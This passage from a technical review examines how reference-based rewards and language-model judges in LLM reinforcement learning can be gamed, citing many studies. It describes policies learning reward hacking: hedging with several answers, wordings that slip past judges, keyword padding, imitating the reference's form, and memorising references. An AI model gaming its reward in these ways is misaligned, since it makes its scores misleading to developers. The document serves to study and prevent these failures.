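The simplest remedy is to give the policy a separate field for one final answer and grade only that field. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the policy write one to five candidate solutions in one field and select exactly one of them in another, so it can generate alternatives without earning credit for all of them. However, the policy can still write "1931 or 1932" in the final-answer field, as it can in the final line that many judges receive.

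The judge therefore also needs a rule for hedged responses, and benchmarks with short factual answers use several. OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has a grading prompt that allows "hedging and guessing" if the response fully includes the reference and contains no incorrect information or contradictions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints the complete rule. It is not entirely clear how the rule applies to "1931 or 1932", which includes a wrong year but doesn't claim that it is right.

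Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) wrote a clearer rule in *SimpleQA Verified*. They ran the original grader ten times on each response and then read the responses on which its verdicts differed most, including hedges and soft refusals. Under their new prompt, a response that gives several candidate answers must commit to one as the more likely, and the grader marks that one. A response that doesn't commit counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

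When the reference is 120,000, the SimpleQA prompt treats a broad answer like "more than 50k" as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) does the same with answers too vague to make a factual claim.

The two newer prompts differ in how they treat additional statements. Haas and colleagues tell the grader to ignore everything that doesn't directly answer the question, while *Cortex* counts an answer as incorrect if it adds a false claim. Ignoring additions avoids rejecting a correct answer over a side remark, but it leaves false additions unpenalized. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) falls between the two. Its judge fills in a form, starting with whether the response commits to an answer, and a serious error cuts most of the score to a quarter even if the answer matches the reference.

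In the bridge example, a rule removes the advantage of hedging if the judge rejects at least 38% of the two-year responses containing the reference and at least half of the three-year ones. However, a single wording that the judge accepts is enough to restore the advantage, because the policy can learn to use it. For example, the judge might reject "1931 or 1932" but accept "1931 (some sources say 1932)". A developer should therefore measure the acceptance rate separately for each way of hedging, ideally on hard questions.

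With a penalty for each extra answer, the judge doesn't have to reject hedged responses outright but must count the answers in them. A second answer raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct exceeds the penalty, so in the example any penalty above 0.25 removes the incentive to hedge. A penalty of 0.5 works in every case, because a second-best guess can't have a probability above one half.

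*WebSeer* (2025) takes a related approach, multiplying a search agent's answer score by a discount for each answer the agent submits. This discourages repeated submissions, but a list of answers in one submission is discounted only once. Length penalties have a similar weakness, as the lists in Wu and colleagues' experiment show.

An F1 score often prevents the worst padding. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent rewarded for making the right tool calls, with no penalty for extra ones, made about 18 calls per task. With F1 rewards it made about three, close to the correct number. But F1 can also hide padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules, the model trained for sufficiency cited nearly everything and had a precision of only 0.702, yet it had the highest F1 score, 0.779. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but the scores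 clearly did not show which model was padding its answers.

### When several answers are correct or the policy is unsure

A rule against multiple answers can reject correct responses. The equation x² = 4 has two solutions, and a complete response must name both. "π/4, or 45°" gives one answer in two forms, but a careless judge could count it as two. The rule should apply only to incompatible answers, and a penalty should count only answers beyond the number the question asks for. These limits are harder to apply if the judge's prompt leaves out the question, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for mathematics.

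If the question asks for any one of several correct answers, a response that names two of them isn't hedging. Penalizing the second answer would teach the policy to leave out correct information. But the reference may list only one of the acceptable answers, so the judge can't always distinguish an additional correct answer from a wrong guess.

Requiring a single answer can also discourage honest expressions of uncertainty. A doctor may want to know the most likely diagnosis and a dangerous alternative that a test should rule out. Haas and colleagues' rule handles this reasonably well. "Probably 1931, but possibly 1932" commits to 1931 and earns the same 0.40 as "1931", so mentioning the alternative doesn't affect the reward. Rejecting every response with a second candidate would train the policy to leave out alternatives even when it is uncertain.

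The rule doesn't help a policy that declines to answer. With a binary reward, "I don't know" earns nothing while a guess at 1931 earns 0.40 on average, so training favours the guess. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks that report plain accuracy. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right on 54.1% and 55.9% of the questions they attempted. But Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unattempted, so its overall accuracy, which is what a binary reward measures, was 19.2%, compared with 55.3% for Gemini.

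A developer can give "I don't know" a small reward, but setting it too high can stop the policy from answering. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), attempts should survive training if pr/b is above 1, where p is the probability that the policy is right when it answers, r is the reward for a correct answer, and b is the reward for "I don't know". In the bridge example, with r = 1, a reward of 0.30 for "I don't know" still favors guessing, while 0.50 favors abstaining.

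An experiment tested this on grade-school mathematics with a small model that was right 70% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at b ≈ 0.70. When the reward for abstaining was far enough above the threshold, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the test problems, because it had learned to abstain on questions it could usually solve.

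## Rewards for resembling the reference's wording and form

A reward can depend on how closely a response resembles the reference, whether or not the response is correct. Some rewards measure resemblance by counting shared words. Others use the probability of the reference's exact text or have a language model compare the two texts. A judge that reads a whole reference response may also give higher scores to responses with a similar length or layout, even if it is prompted to grade only quality. With any of these rewards, a policy may be able to score higher by changing a response's form without improving its content.

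### Counting shared words

A simple measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts together:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the reference is "The patient must not take ibuprofen". The table shows the scores of three responses.

| Response | Correct? | Shared words | Distinct words in total | Overlap |
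|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient must take ibuprofen" | No | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| "The correct answer is that the patient must not take ibuprofen" | Yes | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| "Ibuprofen is contraindicated" | Yes | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |

Leaving out "not" reverses the medical advice but costs less than a harmless introduction does.

Su and colleagues used this word-overlap measure as a reward in some of their runs. With the RLOO algorithm, it raised the policy's score on the multi-subject questions only from 15.0% to 16.6%, while plain matching raised it to 26.3%. In mathematics, the policy scored 44.6% with word overlap and 58.5% with plain matching. Two other algorithms also did worse with word overlap than with plain matching, and one word-overlap run in mathematics ended at 41.7%, below the starting score of 43.4%.

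Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in correct answers lowered their rewards. Another likely cause is that word overlap rewards some wrong answers more than others. If every response to a question is wrong, plain matching usually gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. With word overlap, the policy learns to prefer the wrong answers that share more words with the reference. Questions with no correct responses are common when a policy starts with only 15% of its answers correct.

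The overlap formula alone doesn't explain the failure. When no word repeats, the word-level F1 score, which worked best for the search agent in *R1-Searcher*, equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap), so the two measures rank responses to the same question in the same order. The failure more plausibly arises because exam answers can be worded in many more ways than the names and dates that search questions often ask for.

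Longer references allow a finer comparison. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a response's short word sequences also occur in the reference and penalizes responses that are too short. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used it as a reward for training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 open-ended instructions. The model's average over five instruction-following benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 23.8. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references word by word, reached 26.7 with the same instructions. If the aim is to imitate the references' wording, supervised fine-tuning seems more direct than reinforcement learning with BLEU.

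### The probability of the reference answer

Another approach removes the judge and uses the policy's own probabilities. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning z for a question x, and a program then inserts the reference answer y* where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to this answer:

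R = π(y* | x, z)

This reward, called VeriFree, follows from exact matching. Suppose a checker gives 1 to the exact string y* and 0 to everything else. After the reasoning z, the policy could write many different answers y, and the average reward over them is

Σ π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

All terms but one are zero, so the average is the probability of the reference. Computing it directly gives the same expected reward as sampling an answer and checking it, but with less random variation. It also takes only one pass through the model, because the model doesn't have to generate the reference.

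VeriFree's reward reinforces reasoning that makes the reference likely, and it also sets how strongly the policy learns to write the reference after that reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, would train the policy with full weight to write "6" after this reasoning, which may teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this step little weight because "6" is improbable after such reasoning.

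Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with a judge-based reward. The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: before | MMLU-Pro: judge | MMLU-Pro: VeriFree | SuperGPQA: before | SuperGPQA: judge | SuperGPQA: VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
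| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Because the tests are multiple-choice, a judge's bias can't inflate these scores. Training with VeriFree worked about as well as training with the judge, or slightly better. But the judge was a small model from the General-Reasoner project, apparently the same general-verifier that accepts many wrong answers, so a stronger judge might have produced better results. The judge-based reward also favored resemblance to the reference, because it subtracted up to 0.5 from answers that differed from the reference in length.

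### What a policy could exploit without a judge

VeriFree removes several of the exploits described earlier because it has no judge that an opening such as "Thought process:" could fool. If the policy writes only this opening, its reward is the probability it assigns to the reference without any real reasoning.

Hedging doesn't raise the average reward either, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to at most 1. In the bridge example, reasoning that leads firmly to 1931 earns 0.40 on average, while reasoning that leaves 1931 and 1932 equally likely earns 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.33. JLB instead uses the logarithm of the probability as its reward. The average logarithm is highest when the probabilities match the policy's actual uncertainty, so the policy does better by keeping several answers open than by committing to one.

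VeriFree's main weakness is that it rewards the reference's exact wording. If the reference is "π/4" and the policy correctly reasons to "45°", it may give "π/4" a low probability. It can increase its reward by learning which notation the references tend to use, even if its mathematics doesn't improve. Gupta and Joshi describe this as replacing a judge's false positives with the false negatives of exact matching.

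Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics questions with several equivalent reference answers each, which improved the results only slightly. But they found the equivalents by sampling answers from a stronger model and keeping those that math-verify accepted, so the test covers different notations better than different wordings. The main experiment also used only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, which leaves little room for rewording.

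The probability of a long reference is extremely small because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so a related method, RLPR, uses their mean instead. If each word of the ibuprofen reference is one token, a policy that wrongly concludes that the patient should take ibuprofen might give "not" a probability of 0.05 and the other five words 0.95 each. Another response might reach the correct conclusion but lead the policy to expect different wording, so that "The" and "patient" get 0.20 each and the other four words get 0.90 each.

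| Reasoning | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion, expected wording | 0.039 | 0.80 |
| Correct conclusion, unexpected wording | 0.026 | 0.67 |

Both rewards are higher for the wrong conclusion in this invented case. The mean also gives a single decisive word less weight as the reference gets longer.

The mean probability does better on real data than in this example. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on general questions in which it ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one. This comparison favours graded scores, because yes-or-no verdicts leave many pairs tied. Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. When Jiang and colleagues tried RLPR on open-ended instructions, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.5, only slightly more than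 with supervised fine-tuning.

Another risk is that the policy memorizes the references. Its own probabilities determine the reward, and training directly raises the probability it assigns to the references, so a policy that sees the same questions repeatedly could earn high rewards without reasoning better. Zhou and colleagues found that the probability of the reference rose along with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.82. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because any two quantities that increase during training will correlate.

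### Similarity computed by a language model

Su and colleagues suggest replacing word overlap with the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. The usual measure for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Comparing embeddings can give credit to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. But a sentence and its negation are about the same topic and may have similar embeddings, so "must take ibuprofen" could still score well against "must not take ibuprofen". A policy could also raise its score by covering the reference's topics in similar language while getting the facts wrong.

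BERTScore applies the same idea to individual tokens. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and combines the similarities into an F1 score. Shi and colleagues compared BERTScore with language-model judges and with ROUGE, which measures overlapping words and word pairs.

They first fine-tuned two models on responses that DeepSeek-V3 had written to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new responses per instruction, and the researchers used one of the scoring methods to pick the best and the worst. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In the runs with a judge, the model judged its own work by comparing all ten pairs of its responses to each instruction. For further comparison, the researchers also used ArmoRM, a separate reward model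 trained on preference data.

| How the pairs were chosen | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs, only fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
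| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

BERTScore did better than ROUGE in three of the four comparisons, but both did worse than a judge that saw no reference. Resemblance to a good response is evidently a useful signal, though a weaker one than a judgement of quality.

### Judges that read a whole reference response

Adding the reference to the judge's prompt raised the scores by another 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. This fits the earlier result that references and better instructions together raised the accuracy of 11 judges by 6.8 points on average. Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

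In most of these tests, the judge chose between two responses, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs a score for each one. Shi and colleagues also had the judges rate single responses from 1 to 5, then checked whether the response people preferred had the higher rating. References raised the 11 judges' average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%.

The judge's prompt partly rewards resemblance to the reference. It instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, but also to consider how closely a response matches it and to discourage content beyond it. A policy could therefore earn more reward by leaving out a correct, useful point that isn't in the reference, even though the reference is only one of many good answers.

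Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked only which response was more similar to the reference. Accuracy across the 11 judges was 77.7%, 1.4 points below the main prompt and 4 points above the prompt without a reference. GPT-4o was more accurate to begin with, and the similarity prompt reduced its accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6%, while the main prompt raised it to 87.6%. Choosing the more similar response helps a weak judge, but it can make a strong one less accurate by replacing its own better judgement.

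References also seem to help judges look past polish. In one of the five datasets, the worse response often has an engaging tone or better formatting but doesn't follow the instruction. Adding a reference raised the 11 judges' average accuracy on this dataset from 67.8% to 74.9%. But the dataset wasn't designed to test wrong responses that copy the reference's form, which would be harder for a judge with a reference to grade.

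The training results are weak evidence of whether a policy would exploit these judges. The researchers chose all the preference pairs before DPO began, so the policy couldn't keep adapting to the judge's flaws as it can in online reinforcement learning. The benchmarks also rely on language-model judges, which may reward the style of DeepSeek-V3's responses as well as their content. References helped a great deal with coding and mathematics, which suggests that the gains weren't only stylistic.

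### Separating content from style

Jiang and colleagues tried to reward the content and style of a reference separately without running a judge during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points of each reference response and picks out keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the text. It also writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

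For each key point, a program extracts the keywords from the response and the reference in the order in which they occur. The content score is the average over all key points of

length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, possibly with others in between. Suppose a reference warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and recommends paracetamol, and the keywords are "ibuprofen", "kidneys" and "paracetamol". A response that uses each once in this order scores 1. If it mentions ibuprofen twice, its list has four entries and the score drops to 3/4. But "Ibuprofen is good for the kidneys, so avoid paracetamol" also scores 1, because the keywords don't show how the concepts are related.

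The style score is a weighted sum of the check results. A response can pass checks on length and formatting regardless of its content.

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's average score over the five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Style score only | 18.1 |
| Style score and share of keywords present | 17.8 |
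| Content score only | 28.3 |
| Content and style scores | 31.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 |

Content contributed much more than style. Simply rewarding the share of keywords present added nothing to the style score. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, since the policy wrote very long responses to include more keywords. The full reward did not have this effect, as response length rose at first but then fell and stabilized.

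### Tests for imitation

A developer can test whether a policy has learned to exploit form by rewording its responses without changing their content and grading them again. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that did this with a process reward model, which judges individual reasoning steps. After training with GRPO, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the responses were rephrased. If the reward had risen from 0.50 to 0.80, for example, it would have dropped back to about 0.67. The percentage could be different for a judge that compares answers with a reference.

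The same test works for such a judge, but it needs a control, because rewording can also introduce mistakes or make a text less clear, and either should lower the reward. The developer should therefore reword responses from the starting policy too. If rewording lowers the trained policy's rewards much more than the starting policy's, the trained policy has probably learned to write in a form that the judge scores more highly.

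Jiang and colleagues also trained a policy with the style score alone, which rewards only form, and the policy's average nearly doubled. Some of that gain appears useful. On IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows explicit instructions, the score rose from 22.0% to 28.6%. The starting model had no training in following instructions, so learning a suitable length and layout probably improved its responses.

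A developer can also swap in references with a different style. Shi and colleagues came close to this when they replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with ones from GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3-8B, the final AlpacaEval score dropped from 73.1 to 44.4, while the Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.3. AlpacaEval has more open-ended instructions and Arena-Hard focuses more on coding and mathematics, so style may explain the difference. But GPT-4o-mini is also a weaker model, and much of the AlpacaEval gap already existed after fine-tuning, before any judging. A cleaner test would rewrite the same references in another style without changing their content.

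### When learning the form is useful

Some imitation is harmless or even desirable. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their final answer in a box so that math-verify could find it. This lets the checker grade the answer, though it doesn't make the answer any better. A policy that learns from the references to answer a short question briefly has also learned something useful.

Rewarding imitation does harm when form affects the reward more than correctness does. A developer can test for this by comparing the rewards for a correct response in an unusual form and a wrong one that copies the reference's form. If the wrong response often gets the higher reward, as it does under word overlap in the ibuprofen example, training will teach the policy to favor the reference's form over correctness.

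Even a small preference for form can matter when all the responses in a group are correct. Suppose four of eight correct responses get a reward of 0.95 because they resemble the reference, and the other four get 0.90. Under GRPO, the first four then have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the policy learns to write responses that resemble the reference more closely. A binary reward would make all eight advantages zero. Groups in which every response is correct become more common as the policy gets better at the task.

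## Wrong and incomplete reference answers

A judge can compare a response with its reference perfectly and still give the wrong reward if the reference is faulty. The effect on training depends on the kind of fault.

A wrong reference was incorrect from the start. If a bridge opened in 1931 and the reference gives 1913, the judge rejects every correct response and rewards any response that repeats the mistake. An incomplete reference is correct but omits other acceptable answers. If a question asks for any solution of x² = 4 and the reference is "2", the judge rejects "−2" but doesn't reward false answers. An outdated reference was correct when written but no longer is. After a change of prime minister, the judge penalizes responses that give the new name if the reference still has the old one.

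A reference can also be correct but only one of many good answers, as with a summary. Adding a few more references wouldn't cover all the alternatives. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, a reference helped the judge greatly on questions with a single answer but not on summaries.

### How many references are faulty

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found incomplete references while checking another team's data. That team had collected Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers to DeepScaleR questions, to use as deliberately wrong references. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each question, used math-verify and a GPT-5 judge to compare the supposedly wrong answers with the lists, and removed 16.4% of the data as a result.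 In 9.0% of the data, the original reference had left out a valid answer. Most of the other removed answers were correct but in a form that the first check had missed. The share of incomplete references in DeepScaleR as a whole is probably lower, because this data contained only answers that had failed to match the original references.

The same researchers corrected 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries. They found errors in 372 (62%) of the human-written reference queries. A query has to fit both an ambiguous question and the details of a database, so this rate is weak evidence of how often short factual reference answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements of reasoning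 steps.

Incomplete references are common in factual question answering. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compared human labels on 624 answers with the verdicts of a judge that saw only the references. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. For the same study, people also checked a sample from EVOUNA, a collection of answers that annotators had labelled by comparing them with references. About 30% of the answers marked wrong were factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong.

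When a model writes the references, their quality depends on how well that model can answer the questions. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each of 11 models grade other models' responses using its own answers as references. Compared with ordinary grading, this raised the correlation between a model's ability to answer and its ability to grade by 0.35 on average. Using the most frequent of many sampled answers as the reference helps less on hard questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most frequent answer was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73% of those in AIME 2024.

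None of these audits covers references extracted from web pages, although several of the training sets mentioned earlier, such as WebInstructSub, come from the web. The error rates in those sets could be quite different.

### What a wrong reference does to the reward

Suppose 80 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, and the policy answers 60% of the questions correctly, including 60% of those 80. A judge that always follows the reference marks 48 of the 600 correct responses as incorrect, a false-negative rate of 8%.

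The policy also gives 32 wrong responses to these 80 questions, and the judge rewards a wrong response only if it makes the same mistake as the reference. If the mistakes in the references are typing errors, perhaps 5% of the wrong responses will match by chance, which is one or two. If a related model wrote the references, the policy may tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the wrong responses match, the judge rewards 16 of them, which is 4% of all 400 wrong responses.

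The matches affect training more than these rates suggest. If none of the eight responses to a question matches the wrong reference, the question drops out of training. If one matches, the update strongly reinforces the mistake and penalizes the correct responses. When 5% of the wrong responses match, each response has a 2% chance of matching, so at least one of eight matches in about 15% of groups. When half of the wrong responses match, the chance per response is 20%, and the share of groups with a match rises to 83%. With the same number of wrong references, training therefore reinforces the mistake on about 67 questions instead of about 12.

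Gupta and Joshi report results from training in which the policy's most frequent answer served as the reference. At the start, only 37% of these references were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. This happened because the policy's wrong answers varied so much that few of them matched a wrong reference, and the judge correctly rejected the rest.

### Whether judges follow a wrong reference

The example assumes that the judge follows the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this assumption by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (factual questions), SciQ (school science), and FreshQA (including questions about facts that change over time).

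For each question, the researchers had GPT-4o write one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. They then paired each response with each reference. A judge that follows the reference should accept the two matching pairs and reject the other two, whether or not the reference is true.

There were two main types of replacement. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question, so Bing Russell could replace Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The researchers tested 13 judges with the SimpleQA grading prompt. The table shows how many percentage points seven of the judges lost in accuracy after the swap.

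| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

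The paper concludes that the weakness affects every judge and persists in more capable ones. GPT-5 is a clear exception, since it lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Larger models in the same family weren't reliably better, but the thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

The random swaps caused the largest drops but are the less realistic test. References that absurd would appear in training data mainly through a processing error, such as a column shifted by one row. Plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes that people and models make.

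The researchers tried to fix the problem by changing GPT-4o's prompt. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points for random swaps, but only from 13.0 to 11.2 for plausible ones. Adding examples of swapped references to the prompt helped slightly with random swaps but worsened the results for plausible ones. Having GPT-4o reason before its verdict reduced the drop for plausible swaps to 8.1 points on NQ-Open, but raised the drop for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2. Taking a majority of several reasoned verdicts didn't change this pattern. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

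Judges deviated from the reference most when they had reason to be confident. Their accuracy dropped more when the replacement answer was a famous person, and less for facts that change quickly. When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer, the judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. A judge is therefore unlikely to detect a wrong reference if it would have made the same mistake. This is a particular risk when a related model wrote the references.

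### Why ignoring the reference is a poor repair

A judge that recognises a wrong reference could improve the reward by accepting correct responses anyway. This rarely worked without side effects for plausible swaps on SciQ. The table gives the percentage of responses each judge accepted.

| Judge | Correct response, wrong reference | Wrong response that matches a wrong reference | Wrong response, correct reference |
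|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.5 | 94.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.2 | 97.3 | 30.6 |

When the reference was wrong, GPT-4o often rejected responses that repeated the mistake, but it almost never accepted correct ones. Rejecting both kinds of response is less harmful in training than it sounds, because a group in which every response earns zero doesn't change the policy.

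Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of the correct responses when the reference was wrong, but it also accepted nearly a third of the wrong responses when the reference was correct. In the example with 1,000 questions, it would accept about 28 of the 48 correct responses to questions with wrong references. The policy also gives 368 wrong responses to the 920 questions with correct references. If these are as plausible as the swapped answers, the judge would accept about 113 of them, and so add about four times as many errors as it removed.

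Even a judge that departs from the reference only when it is confident will sometimes be wrong, because it cannot distinguish a mistaken reference from an updated one that contradicts what it learned in training. If the reference names the new prime minister and the judge learned the name of the old one, it will reject correct responses when it overrides the reference. The smaller drops on fast-changing facts suggest that judges follow the reference somewhat more often in such cases.

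### Training on wrong references

After cleaning their data, Zhu and Kang had 12,769 mathematics questions whose references were almost certainly all wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these questions with GRPO, using math-verify as the grader. Compared with training on correct references, this lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another set of competition problems. The resulting policy did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

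This is close to the worst case in the example above, because the same model had written the wrong references. The policy could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct references. Its answers also became less varied. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the model had before training.

Wrong references should do less harm when the policy rarely matches them, but one result seems to contradict this. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, the policy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. This may be because updates strongly reinforced any response that matched by accident, and since all the references were random, there were no correct ones to counteract this.

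Most references in real datasets are correct. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct references with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and by 9.8 points with 100%. The 1.5-point drop could be noise on its own, but accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong references rose.

They also tested errors that people had made by training five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 BIRD examples and on the corrected versions. The reward depended on whether the policy's query returned the same result as the reference query. Models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set.

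Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report that some models are more tolerant of wrong references. They replaced a share of the references with the policy's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references replaced, while Llama's results worsened once half were wrong. Llama's training reward was similar at every level of replacement, which suggests that it was memorizing the references whether or not they were correct.

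A Qwen model can improve on the MATH-500 benchmark without learning anything from the references, so Qwen's tolerance of wrong references isn't good evidence that they are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

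These experiments all computed the reward with rules or by running the queries, not with a language-model judge, so they show what happens when the grader follows the reference. A judge that sometimes departs from the reference could do better or worse.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Each training step combines updates from many questions, so the effect of wrong references also depends on whether their errors are related. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies this by using the policy's most frequent answer as the reference and comparing the resulting updates with those from correct references.

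If 8% of the references in a batch of 256 questions are wrong, about 20 questions push the policy in a wrong direction. Suppose these 20 errors are equally strong. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large as a single error. If they all point the same way, the sum is 20 times as large. The useful updates from correct references share a direction, so their sum grows faster with batch size than the sum of unrelated errors.

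In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the most frequent answer, which served as the reference, was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of those questions, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong reference. Wilson and colleagues also reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, and the expected direction of the update stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones turned the update away from that direction.

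By this reasoning, scattered typing errors are less harmful than a mistake repeated throughout the dataset. If the model that wrote the references always rounds too early or ignores the units in the question, the policy can learn to do the same. The result applies to individual updates, though, and small differences can accumulate, and training with correct references still gave better final results.

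References that the policy keeps rewriting are especially risky. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also used the policy's most frequent answers as references, and accuracy first improved, then deteriorated rapidly. The policy learned its own mistakes and then produced more references containing them, so the references became less accurate as training went on. With the wrong references excluded, performance stayed stable.

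### Finding and repairing faulty references

Adjusting the training algorithm has not solved the problem. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half of the references wrong, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct references. One variant, which corrects the rewards using the error rate, failed even with the true rate. Its correction is an average and doesn't identify which questions have wrong references.

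A common way to find wrong reference answers is to sample many answers to each question and compare the most frequent one with the reference. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined how reliable this is by sampling 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500. Very frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of intermediate frequency could be either.

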